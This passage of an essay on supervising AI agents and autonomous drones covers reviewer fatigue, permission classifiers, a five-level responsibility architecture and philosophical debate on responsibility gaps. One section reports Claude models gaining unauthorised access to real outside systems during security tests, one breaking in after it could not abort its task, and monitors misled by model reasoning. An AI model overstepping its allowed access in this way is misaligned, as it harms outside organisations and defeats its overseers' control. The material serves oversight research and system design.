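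The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the people who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that professionals working on their own projects could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands. With a detection rate of 5 per cent and the previous section's costs, reviewing would be worthwhile only if more than one action in 25 went wrong.

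People did better in a smaller randomised experiment on agents that go beyond their task, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Thirty-four participants decided on actions as they came up, including seven that overreached, and approved 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. They may have been more alert than Anthropic's testers because they saw seven bad requests rather than one.

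### Checking hard and missing the fault

Supervisors can also fail even when they work hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code for them, some of it with defects that produced no error message. Participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their ability to find defects varied a great deal from task to task while their confidence hardly changed, so a manager who asked how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about how well they had checked.

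*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished output, so they have to supervise while the agents run. The paper may be right about the errors, but live supervision requires much more attention, which is already in short supply.

Agents can take over some of the checking. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who made, noticed and fixed each error when one person worked with several AI agents on three experiments. The person noticed 12 per cent of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person often spotted results that needed scientific judgement, especially with the help of charts one agent had drawn. The person also made mistakes, such as saying in the third experiment that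 the team had collected no data yet, and the lead agent responded by pointing to the files on disk. The percentages come from a record of corrections, so they leave out errors that everyone missed.

For the search team, this suggests adding a second program that compares each proposed landing spot with the camera images and alerts the coordinator if it detects a person. It would have to differ enough from the landing software not to miss the same things.

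### When the machine is an "employee"

Some organisations now give AI agents names, job titles and a manager. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how well people check an agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of these managers took part in an experiment, and Wiles and colleagues analysed the responses of the 813 who passed an attention check.

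Each manager had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Managers in the same field got the same drafts, and only the supposed author varied, at random. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read a similar description of a human employee called Alex.

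Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall (*R*), the share of the errors that a manager found, with precision (*P*), the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A manager who flags every line has high recall but low precision, so the score doesn't reward indiscriminate flagging.

Across all 813 managers, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The estimated effect on F1 was −0.003, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.04 to +0.03, so a large general effect is unlikely. Managers missed most of the errors under either label, and those in the AI-tool group found 41 per cent.

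The label did matter among managers whose own organisations already had AI agents on their charts.

| Outcome in this subgroup | With the AI-tool label | Change with the AI-employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Managers who asked for further review | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability managers gave themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability managers gave the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

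Accuracy fell by about 16 per cent relative to the starting figure. Wiles and colleagues saw no comparable drop when the supposed author was a human employee, so the word "employee" alone does not explain it. In an interview for HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said these managers passed the work along because they felt "it's already not my job".

The requests for further review can be interpreted more favourably. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting it if they had found fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting it if they had found more. In the subgroup, managers who saw the AI-employee label reviewed less well, but the label made them about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to request further review.

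This result needs replication. If the survey's 23 per cent also held among those who finished, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or about 60 for each label. The difference between the subgroup and other managers was statistically significant for accuracy and for requests for review, but not at the usual 5 per cent level for accountability. Managers were also not randomly assigned to organisations with AI agents on their charts. Those organisations were larger on average, and their managers in the sample were more junior. Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern for daily AI use, firm size or working in the technology industry, but other differences could still explain it.

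The trial's public registration (Bedard 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) lists the main outcomes but does not mention this subgroup. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team planned the comparison in advance. HRD describes the same pattern in the paper's July version, with little effect on most managers and about 16 per cent lower error detection in the subgroup.

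Some summaries leave out the subgroup. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, wrote that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when the work was attributed to an "AI employee". BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the consulting firm where Wiles's co-authors work, gives the same figure for a study of more than 1,200 managers. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, does report that the overall differences were insignificant. Companies that already list agents on their charts have some reason to test how well their managers check them, but the experiment gives other companies little reason to think that a name or job title alone will make their managers careless.

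Wiles recommends that each agent have a human owner who answers for its errors. That would make it clearer whom to ask after a mistake, but the experiment did not test whether owners check more carefully.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct evidence supports asking people for approval less often. In Anthropic's new default mode, the classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to manual approval. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The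 classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

People may also review plans more carefully than single actions. Users of the same coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes and 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. Some of the rejected plans must reflect taste more than caution, but a coordinator would probably think harder about a plan such as "search the east ridge, landing only above the tree line" than about her fortieth landing request of the day.

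Letting users write the rules in advance worked less well. In the randomised experiment on overreach, another group wrote permission policies before the agent started. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval at the time of the action, although only 16 of those participants had written policies. This is a problem for the mountain search, where the coordinator's real control over the landing came from limits she had set beforehand. She would have had to anticipate a bystander when she set them. The rescue service could help by testing her limits on recordings of past searches.

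Better requests should also help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even though the script can contain any instructions. A drone's request would have the same problem if it gave only map coordinates. A photograph of the landing area with any people marked would give the coordinator something to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* also proposes that permission should depend on whether an action is reversible. Turning a camera is easy to undo and hardly needs her approval, while a landing that hits someone cannot be undone.

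The case for workload limits is strong in principle, because as the number of machines rises, each one waits longer for the leader's attention and gets less of it. But neither the fan-out formula nor the general finding that oversight declines gives a safe number of drones. A rescue service could find its own limit by running the same exercise with two, three and four drones and counting what the coordinator misses.

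The Anthropic experiment suggests that rotating reviewers to limit fatigue would not achieve much alone. Even if fatigue explains the whole fall in detection from 17 to 5 per cent, replacing each reviewer before the fiftieth request would at best keep detection near 17 per cent, so about five in six dangerous commands would still get through. A new coordinator would also not know what the drones had been doing.

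A useful way to measure supervision is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the supervisor catches, much as airport security services project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Anthropic's experiment did this, and its result was far more informative than the 97 per cent approval rate. The estimate is rough when few errors are planted. If a coordinator catches 12 of 20 planted bad landings, the measured detection rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 per cent.

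It is less clear whether planted errors also keep supervisors alert. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted error, so the experiment could not show a lasting effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, visible failures sometimes prompted people to check more closely, but the effect did not always last. Either way, a rescue service should plant its errors in exercises, because a false alarm during a real search would take the coordinator's attention away from the walker.

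## How can a team be built so that every action traces back to a person?

The coordinator cannot watch four drones closely enough to stop a bad landing once it has begun, so somebody has to decide beforehand which landings the drones may make without her approval. Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, proposes a way to do this for a whole team in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*. Legal authorities presume that people are ultimately responsible for what automated systems do, and after an accident an inquiry will try to identify those people. His overriding requirement for engineers is therefore that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action of the team "to an identifiable person, or role-holder" in the organisation that uses or supplies it.

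Learning systems make it hard to trace every action to a person, because nobody can be sure how they will behave. Gillespie wants designers to answer three questions before anyone relies on a team that includes them. Can they design the team so that an identifiable person or organisation is clearly liable for the consequences of every action? What guidance would make responsibility clear to everyone involved, including regulators? And how will the people who might be liable come to trust the system enough to do their work?

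An organisation would be a valid answer to the first question, but the requirement is for a person or role-holder inside it. The stricter wording is more useful after an accident because it identifies someone who can explain a design decision to an inquiry, such as the manufacturer's head of flight software.

### One leader and five levels

Gillespie borrows his structure from 4D/RCS, a reference architecture for unmanned vehicles that engineers modelled on military chains of command. It consists of nodes, each a person, a machine or a mixture of the two. Every node reports to exactly one node on the level above, and a single human is at the top.

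| Level | What it does | In the mountain search |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Team leader | Sets goals, priorities and criteria for success | The coordinator |
| 2. Human-machine interface | Turns her aims into goals for the system and brings her the problems it cannot solve | Her control station |
| 3. Dynamic task manager | Divides people and machines among the tasks | The planning program |
| 4. Task management | Runs one task | Software in charge of searching the east ridge |
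| 5. Resources | Carry out the work | The drones and the two rescuers |

Sensor data can travel from any level to all the levels above it, so the coordinator can look up what a particular drone saw. Orders travel down one level at a time. If two tasks need the same drone, the planning program settles the conflict, because it is the lowest level with a view of every task. The interface also monitors the coordinator for signs of overload, such as slow responses, and offers her ways to reduce her workload. The planning program can suggest changes to her duties but has no authority to make them.

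Each node has an authorised power, the set of actions it may take without referring to its superior. Anything outside the set is forbidden. A node can contain software that behaves unpredictably, as long as the node's actions stay within the set. The limits of all the nodes together bound what the team can do.

### How a node reaches a decision

Suppose a drone has found the walker and receives an order to land near him. The node first checks that the task itself is within its authorised power. Its sensory processing function interprets the camera images and distance readings. A world model combines this interpretation with the node's existing records to produce a map of the slopes, rocks and people around the walker. The node then predicts the results of several options, such as landing on a ledge to the north, landing on grass to the west, or staying in the air. A value judgement function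 ranks the options by the criteria that came with the order, such as closeness to the walker and battery use.

The top option goes to the behaviour generator, the part of the node that acts, which compares the predicted consequences with the node's authorised power. If landing on the grass passes this check, the drone lands. Otherwise, the behaviour generator tries the next option. If no option passes, the drone goes into a fail-safe mode and informs the node above, which reconsiders its own options and may pass the problem further up until it reaches the coordinator. Gillespie also wants triggers that always refer certain critical actions to the leader, since she could never query every decision herself.

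A machine can fail safe without stopping. Gillespie describes a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and offers her an approved medicine. She has a legal right to refuse it, so if she does, the robot offers it again five minutes later. After several refusals, it asks for an outside medical judgement.

### Why the final check does not learn

Machine learning can go almost anywhere in this design. It can interpret images, predict consequences and rank options, although Gillespie thinks the level above may need to confirm a learning system's ranking. He keeps it out of the behaviour generator, which has to block unreasonable solutions because "AI will always generate a solution". If the behaviour generator also learned, its limits could drift, and nobody could say in advance what the node might do. If the limits are fixed, engineers can test them, and a leader who knows the range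 of the node's actions can answer for it without understanding its reasoning.

As an exception, he allows the check to include a comparison tool that engineers developed with AI techniques, if thorough testing shows that the tool no longer changes after installation and behaves deterministically. This seems too generous. A neural network that has stopped learning is deterministic, because it always gives the same answer for the same image, but its engineers still cannot list the images it will get wrong. The leader needs a rule that she can read and whose results she can predict, such as "No landing within 30 metres of a person", although another part of the drone still has to detect the person.

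### The search drone's limits

The coordinator originally let the drones land wherever the ground allowed. Under Gillespie's design, the rescue service would replace that permission with a more exact rule. A drone may land without the coordinator's approval if its cameras have covered all the ground within 30 metres of the spot in the past ten seconds and nobody, including the walker, is in that area. Otherwise it must hover, send her a photograph with any people marked, and wait for her approval. If its battery falls to the reserve before she replies, it must fly back to base.

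A drone could land by itself on an empty plateau to save power, but it would have to refer any landing within 30 metres of a person to the coordinator. It would have referred the landing that injured the bystander, even without detecting the bystander, because it was landing beside the walker. The coordinator would have had until the battery ran out to decide, instead of a few seconds, and she could have asked for a second photograph from another angle.

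The limit gives less protection in places where the drone has not yet found anyone. If the software missed a hiker sitting under a tree, the check would allow the drone to land ten metres from her.

The original drone's log did not record the reasons for the landing. A log of the steps in Gillespie's node would also record the order, the world model at that moment, the ranked options, the result of the check, and the version of the limits in force, with the name of the person who set them. An inquiry could use this log to find where the process went wrong.

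| What the log contains | Whom the inquiry would question |
|---|---|
| The bystander is in the images but not in the world model | The maker's engineer in charge of detecting people |
| The bystander is in the world model, and the limits allowed the landing | The person who set the limits |
| The limits forbade the landing, but the check passed it | The engineer in charge of the check, at the maker or the installer |
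| The drone asked, and the coordinator approved a photograph with the bystander in it | The coordinator, and whoever decided how many requests she had to handle |

The log might still not show why a learned ranking put the grass above the ledge. Investigators would need that explanation less, because they could ask why somebody had permitted both options.

### Tracking and tracing

A team could record a name for every action even if none of those people had much influence over what the machines did. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) set a more demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will, which holds that people control what they do when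 their actions come from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons.

The resulting standard has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, people must always be able to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

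If the original drone's software used only the slope and the distance to the walker, the drone failed the tracking condition. The coordinator had a strong reason not to hurt anyone, and someone was standing where the drone came down, yet neither fact affected the landing. Gillespie's design does better because its limits turn some of the coordinator's reasons into conditions that the drone must meet. But the limits cover only the reasons that somebody thought of in advance. A human rescuer would back off if a frightened walker waved them away, but a drone with only a distance rule would not. When the drone refers a landing to the coordinator, she can respond to anything she sees in the photograph. The design therefore satisfies the tracking condition better when it refers a decision to her than when it lets a node act alone.

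The tracing condition is easier to meet than Gillespie's requirement because it needs only one human somewhere in the chain, whereas he wants an identifiable person for every decision. But it also requires that person to have understanding, which a name in a log doesn't prove. The coordinator may have had one day of training. The engineer who chose the 30-metre limit may have left the company, and his successor may not know why he chose it. The architecture meets the tracing condition only if the organisations around it also train their leaders and record why they set each limit.

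### Who sets the limits, and who can change them

Gillespie concedes that his design puts the burden of safety on whoever specifies what a node must refer upward. In the mountain search, that could be the maker, who knows the sensors best, the installer, who knows the configuration, the rescue service, which knows the terrain, or the coordinator, who knows the day's conditions. Suppose the maker sets a default limit of 30 metres, the installer reduces it to 10 so that the drones can land in woodland, and nobody tells the coordinator. An inquiry could identify everyone who set or changed the limit without finding anyone who had judged it safe for a search among hikers.

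A more serious weakness is that machines can change the limits. The design allows the level above a node to change that node's limits temporarily if the higher level's own predictions permit it. The level above the drones is software, and its predictions may come from machine learning. The software in charge of the east ridge could therefore widen a drone's permission to land because a learned model predicted that the ridge would be empty. The drone's final check would still contain no machine learning, but it would enforce a limit that depended on a learned prediction. A rescue service could prevent this by letting machines tighten limits but allowing only people to loosen them.

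Some limits are also hard to write down. The final check is essentially whether an action's consequences are reasonable, and Gillespie calls reasonableness "a societal and legal term, not an engineering one". Engineers can often translate it into distances and speeds for a drone. That doesn't work for the planning program when the question is, for example, how long the north slope should wait while a drone watches over an injured man. Gillespie expects lawyers, social scientists and engineers to need repeated discussions about such limits. He understands why designers might want AI to judge them, but warns that this would weaken the safeguard.

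Tight limits also produce referrals, each of which takes some of the leader's scarce attention. Gillespie says the false alarm rate must be low for people to keep trusting the system, but engineers may have to accept more missed people to achieve this. Suppose the four drones plan 60 landings an hour between them, and three of the spots are near people. A sensitive detector notices people at 95 per cent of those spots, but also mistakes rocks and shadows for people at 20 per cent of the others. The coordinator then gets about 14 referrals an hour, and four in five are false alarms. A less sensitive detector might raise false alarms at only 5 per cent of the empty spots but notice people at only 80 per cent of the occupied ones. Referrals fall to about five an hour, but a drone lands near somebody it has not detected about once every 100 minutes, instead of once in nearly seven hours. The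 service might do better to cut the number of landings, for instance by having the drones rest at base.

Nobody knows how often a real team of this kind would refer decisions to its leader. Engineers have used 4D/RCS in ground robots, but Gillespie does not test his version on a working team. He illustrates it with imagined cases, including the care robot and a planetary rover.

### Agents that plan and act in one step

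The architecture depends on a clear boundary between the part that plans and the part that authorises. In an agent built on a large language model, the same model interprets the situation, weighs the options and writes the command. The model processes an instruction such as "do not delete customer records" along with the rest of its input. The instruction may well influence the plan, but no separate function checks the finished plan against it.

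Developers can add a check outside the model by limiting the permissions of the accounts and programs that carry out its commands. If an agent's account lacks permission to delete records, the database will reject a delete command, whatever the model's reasoning. The classifier in Anthropic's coding agent also works outside the main model, but it is a learned system and misses some dangerous commands. By Gillespie's standard, it would count as an extra reviewer and could not replace fixed permissions.

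Permissions also help an inquiry find the people involved. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object to explaining a failure by an agent's "autonomous behaviour", because this hides the human decisions behind it. If an agent deletes a live system, they argue, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. Three people in three companies may have made these decisions. The decision about permissions is usually the easiest to trace to an individual, because somebody had to grant the agent access to that particular system.

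### When the boundary was never closed

A limit outside the model works only if someone has set it up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a target computer in a fictional scenario. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None specified which systems the model was allowed to access.

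The testers intended the closed network to limit what the models could do. Without it, the testers had only a statement in the prompt that incorrectly described the models' surroundings. In Gillespie's terms, the models were working from a false world model, and there was no final check on their plans before they acted on the internet.

The models' own restraint did not reliably make up for the network being open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of that episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to faults in both the models and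 the set-up, but believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been closed as planned.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Gillespie's nodes always have a fail-safe mode as a last resort, and an agent similarly needs a permitted way to give up. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before they run it, because agents often look for other routes when a task is unsolvable.

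The incidents also suggest that a check is safer with independent evidence. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. The search drone's check could fail in a similar way if it accepted the landing software's conclusion that the ground was clear. Giving the check its own reading from a separate sensor would be safer.

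According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The drone's maker and installer could easily have a similar misunderstanding, each believing the other had switched on a no-landing zone.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants someone to verify that configuration before every test. Prompts should state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the surroundings. A classifier blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Before testing begins, outside partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision.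 The rescue service could copy this by placing a dummy 20 metres from a landing spot before each search and checking that the drone refuses to land without approval.

### Owners, logs and a way to stop

Rules for AI agents increasingly require some mix of named owners, logs and a stop function, which serve different purposes. In the Anthropic incidents, the logs were good enough to reconstruct events, but they could not prevent harm while nobody was reading them. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, all of it logged. For most tests, however, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of records, and only afterwards. It did not find the first three incidents until July 2026, when it searched about 141,000 records after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case. That search missed some records, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August.

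A stop function is useful when harm develops more slowly than people react. Someone watching a 10-hour run could have ended it. For landings, the coordinator needs the referral instead.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI, and that it forbids models to try to evade human oversight. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is close to Gillespie's fail-safe, but Microsoft plans to instil it through training. A trained disposition may make a model less likely to test its limits, but it is still part of the system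 those limits are meant to contain. The draft is also not yet in effect, as Microsoft is consulting the public and expects a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

In its customer terms, Microsoft requires anyone who builds applications, including autonomous ones, on its AI services to use strong technical controls outside the model to govern the applications' decisions and actions. Microsoft's own workplace agent, Copilot Cowork, combines user approvals with permission-based access, according to the company's report on responsible AI.

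The European Union has legislated for all three features, though not specifically for agents. Its AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The people who oversee such a system must be able to halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar. An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Medsker and Virmani write that meaningful enforcement of the Act has slipped to 2027 or 2028.

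The Act's demand for authority as well as competence matters because an owner who cannot change a machine's permissions can answer questions after an accident but cannot prevent the next one. In the mountain search, the head of drone operations at the rescue service could own the 30-metre limit and be the only person allowed to loosen it. An engineer at the maker could own the software that detects people, and tell the service whenever an update changes it. The coordinator could own the search area and the test with the dummy before each flight. She should not be the named owner of the detector's sensitivity, because she can neither inspect nor adjust it.

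## Can a leader be responsible for a choice they could neither foresee nor control?

An inquiry can learn from a detailed log whom to question, but not whether that person deserves blame. Suppose the maker, the installer, the rescue service and the coordinator can all show that they took care, but a bystander is in hospital because of a choice that nobody foresaw or had time to stop. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is morally responsible for this kind of harm.

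### The argument for a gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If she uses the machine as the manual describes and causes harm, she is responsible. If the machine does something the manual rules out, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, its manufacturer is.

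No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child and injures him. The parents did not choose the gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it. It was not exactly a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias adds that people cannot look inside a neural network to see what information it lacks, so no engineer could have found out from the search drone's network that it ignored bystanders.

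In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. They also cannot control a machine that learns from experience, any more than parents control children who have left home. The commander's orders influenced the aircraft but did not determine what it did. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their officers' control but not enough understanding to deserve punishment. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death.

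Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine makes its own choice, the people who built and deployed it may have had neither control nor foresight.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

The first two steps are mainly Matthias's, while the third, and the search through the candidates one by one, come from Sparrow.

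The argument applies less easily to the search drone than to Sparrow's aircraft. Sparrow grants that if a weapon's autonomy means only that people cannot always predict what it will do, using it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts that shells may land off target and remains responsible when they do. For Sparrow, the responsibility gap arises only when a machine acts on something like ends of its own, which the search drone does not have. Matthias's argument requires only unpredictability and a lack of control, but his examples are mostly machines that keep learning in use. If the drone's software stopped learning before delivery, its maker could have tested the exact version that injured the bystander, and so has a weaker excuse than the maker of the galloping dog.

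Few critics attack the third premise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, accepts it for present machines on the grounds that there is no point in blaming something that people's reactions cannot affect. It leaves open whether machines might one day feel pain, but says that feeling pain would not be enough to make them responsible. Most replies concern what the people around the machine controlled and knew.

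### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that a commander has more of it than the argument assumes. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome *x* occurs if there is an order she can give such that

- if she gave it, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, *x* would not occur in any of them.

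The coordinator had no control over whether the drone injured this bystander, which Himmelreich calls a particular outcome. It fails the first condition because in many similar situations the drone would have landed a few metres away. But she did control what he calls a probabilistic outcome, that the drones land where they choose and may hurt somebody. This happens whenever she gives permission and never without it. She therefore controlled whether people near the drones ran a risk, and he thinks this is enough control to help make her responsible.

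Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The example proves less than it seems to, because the killer's machine always kills someone, while the coordinator's permission usually hurts nobody. When one possible outcome is that nobody gets hurt, control over the outcome means little until we know how likely the harm was and what she hoped to gain. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still count.

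Another of his cases is closer to the search. A mountain rescue commander orders rangers to attempt a rescue that everyone knows is risky, and the climber and one ranger die. Himmelreich thinks the commander is answerable, meaning others can demand a justification for the risk and perhaps an apology, but is blameworthy only if something more was wrong, such as negligence. This seems right for the coordinator too. But the coordinator needs a better justification, because the ranger knew about the danger and faced it as part of the job, while the bystander was just out walking.

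The definition also covers more people than Himmelreich discusses. The drone company controls whether "the company sells the drones, and somebody or nobody gets hurt". He avoids this problem by assuming an idealised army in which no two people's areas of control overlap, but they do overlap in a rescue service that buys drones from one firm and has another install them.

### Acting under supervision

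Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, denies that such machines act on their own. A self-driving car pursues a goal, follows rules and defers to people who can stop it or change it, though it can't defend its conduct as a responsible agent could. Whether it acts independently depends on who set the goal. A child playing with toys while a parent watches is acting independently. If the parent tells her to rake leaves and makes sure she does it properly, the two are acting together, even though the child does most of the work. Likewise, a car driving someone to the grocery store is acting together with the person who set that goal.

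Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun. The adult is plainly the one responsible, and Nyholm thinks the same is true of people who start, supervise and manage a machine's work.

The robbery is a poor model for the search, because the adult wanted the robbery to happen and the coordinator wanted nobody hurt. Suppose instead that the child raking leaves swings the rake and hits a passer-by. Whether the parent is to blame depends on whether the child was old enough to use a rake and how closely the parent was watching. Nyholm's account gives a good reason to count the coordinator among those responsible, but it does not show that she did anything wrong.

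To decide who is most responsible, Nyholm would ask who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who roughly understands how it works. In the search, the coordinator set the aim and held the recall key. The way the drone picked a spot reflected the preferences of its maker, and perhaps its installer, and the maker understood it best. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about responsibility gaps are still justified when several people are involved but aren't obviously collaborating. The coordinator and the maker's engineers may never have met. Nyholm acknowledges this difficulty and leaves it unsolved. He also concedes that there could be real gaps if people completely lost control of a machine. The coordinator's few seconds probably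 weren't a complete loss of control, since Nyholm includes indirect control, such as the power to update or withdraw a machine.

### Fault in the decision to deploy

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can be responsible for the results of what they started even after they lose control of it. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car during the seizure, but he knew about the risk when he decided to drive. According to the chapter, people can be responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, were able to weigh their options, and knew or should have known what might happen. People who send out autonomous weapons or ride in autonomous cars cannot tell who will be hit, but they know what kinds of accident are possible.

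The example is persuasive largely because readers suspect the driver should have stayed at home. Had his doctor cleared him to drive after ten years without a seizure, he would seem far less at fault. Every driver knows he might hit a cyclist, so knowing about a risk cannot be enough to deserve blame. The chapter does not quite claim otherwise, because it defines a responsible person as a proper candidate for blame or punishment, who need not receive either. Whether that person is actually to blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

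Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a machine's autonomy does not excuse negligence, recklessness or malice. If an engineer sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the danger to bystanders, she is to blame when it injures them. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only where everybody took due care. But people who take due care are also blameless when an ordinary machine fails. If the team's winch had snapped after a proper inspection, nobody would call it a responsibility gap. Königs says that believers in gaps have not identified any conduct that would deserve blame with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one.

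Himmelreich's definition of a gap suggests an answer, because it requires that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A human pilot who saw the bystander and landed anyway would have been at fault. If the rescue service takes care in replacing him with a drone, nobody is at fault for the same landing. The winch, by contrast, never replaced anyone's judgement. Königs objects that the comparison is unclear, because one can always imagine a human with an excuse, such as a pilot with the sun in his eyes. That is a fair criticism of any single comparison, but over thousands of landings some human pilots would have been careless. A service that switches to drones replaces those blameworthy mistakes with blameless ones, and it may still injure fewer people.

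### What she ought to have known

Whether the coordinator took a reasonable risk depends on what she knew and what she should have found out. If she never asked how the drones choose a landing spot, she may truthfully say after the injury that she had no idea they ignored bystanders. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, because her position required her to ask. The handbook chapter compares such ignorance to that of a driver who runs a red light and says he did not know the rule. Her fault was failing to ask the maker before the search, when she could easily have done so.

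A second coordinator does ask, and learns that the maker tested the drones near people and that failures were rare, though nobody can explain how the drones choose between landing spots. She sets a minimum distance from people and lets the drones land, because the walker may be dying of cold. One of them fails to detect a bystander. The coordinator took a reasonable risk and has to answer for it, but she does not deserve blame if her reasons were good.

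A third coordinator is just as careful, but her drone drops its spare battery to save weight, and the battery hits a person below. Nobody had reason to expect the drone to do this. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that there may be a real responsibility gap when the consequences were unforeseeable.

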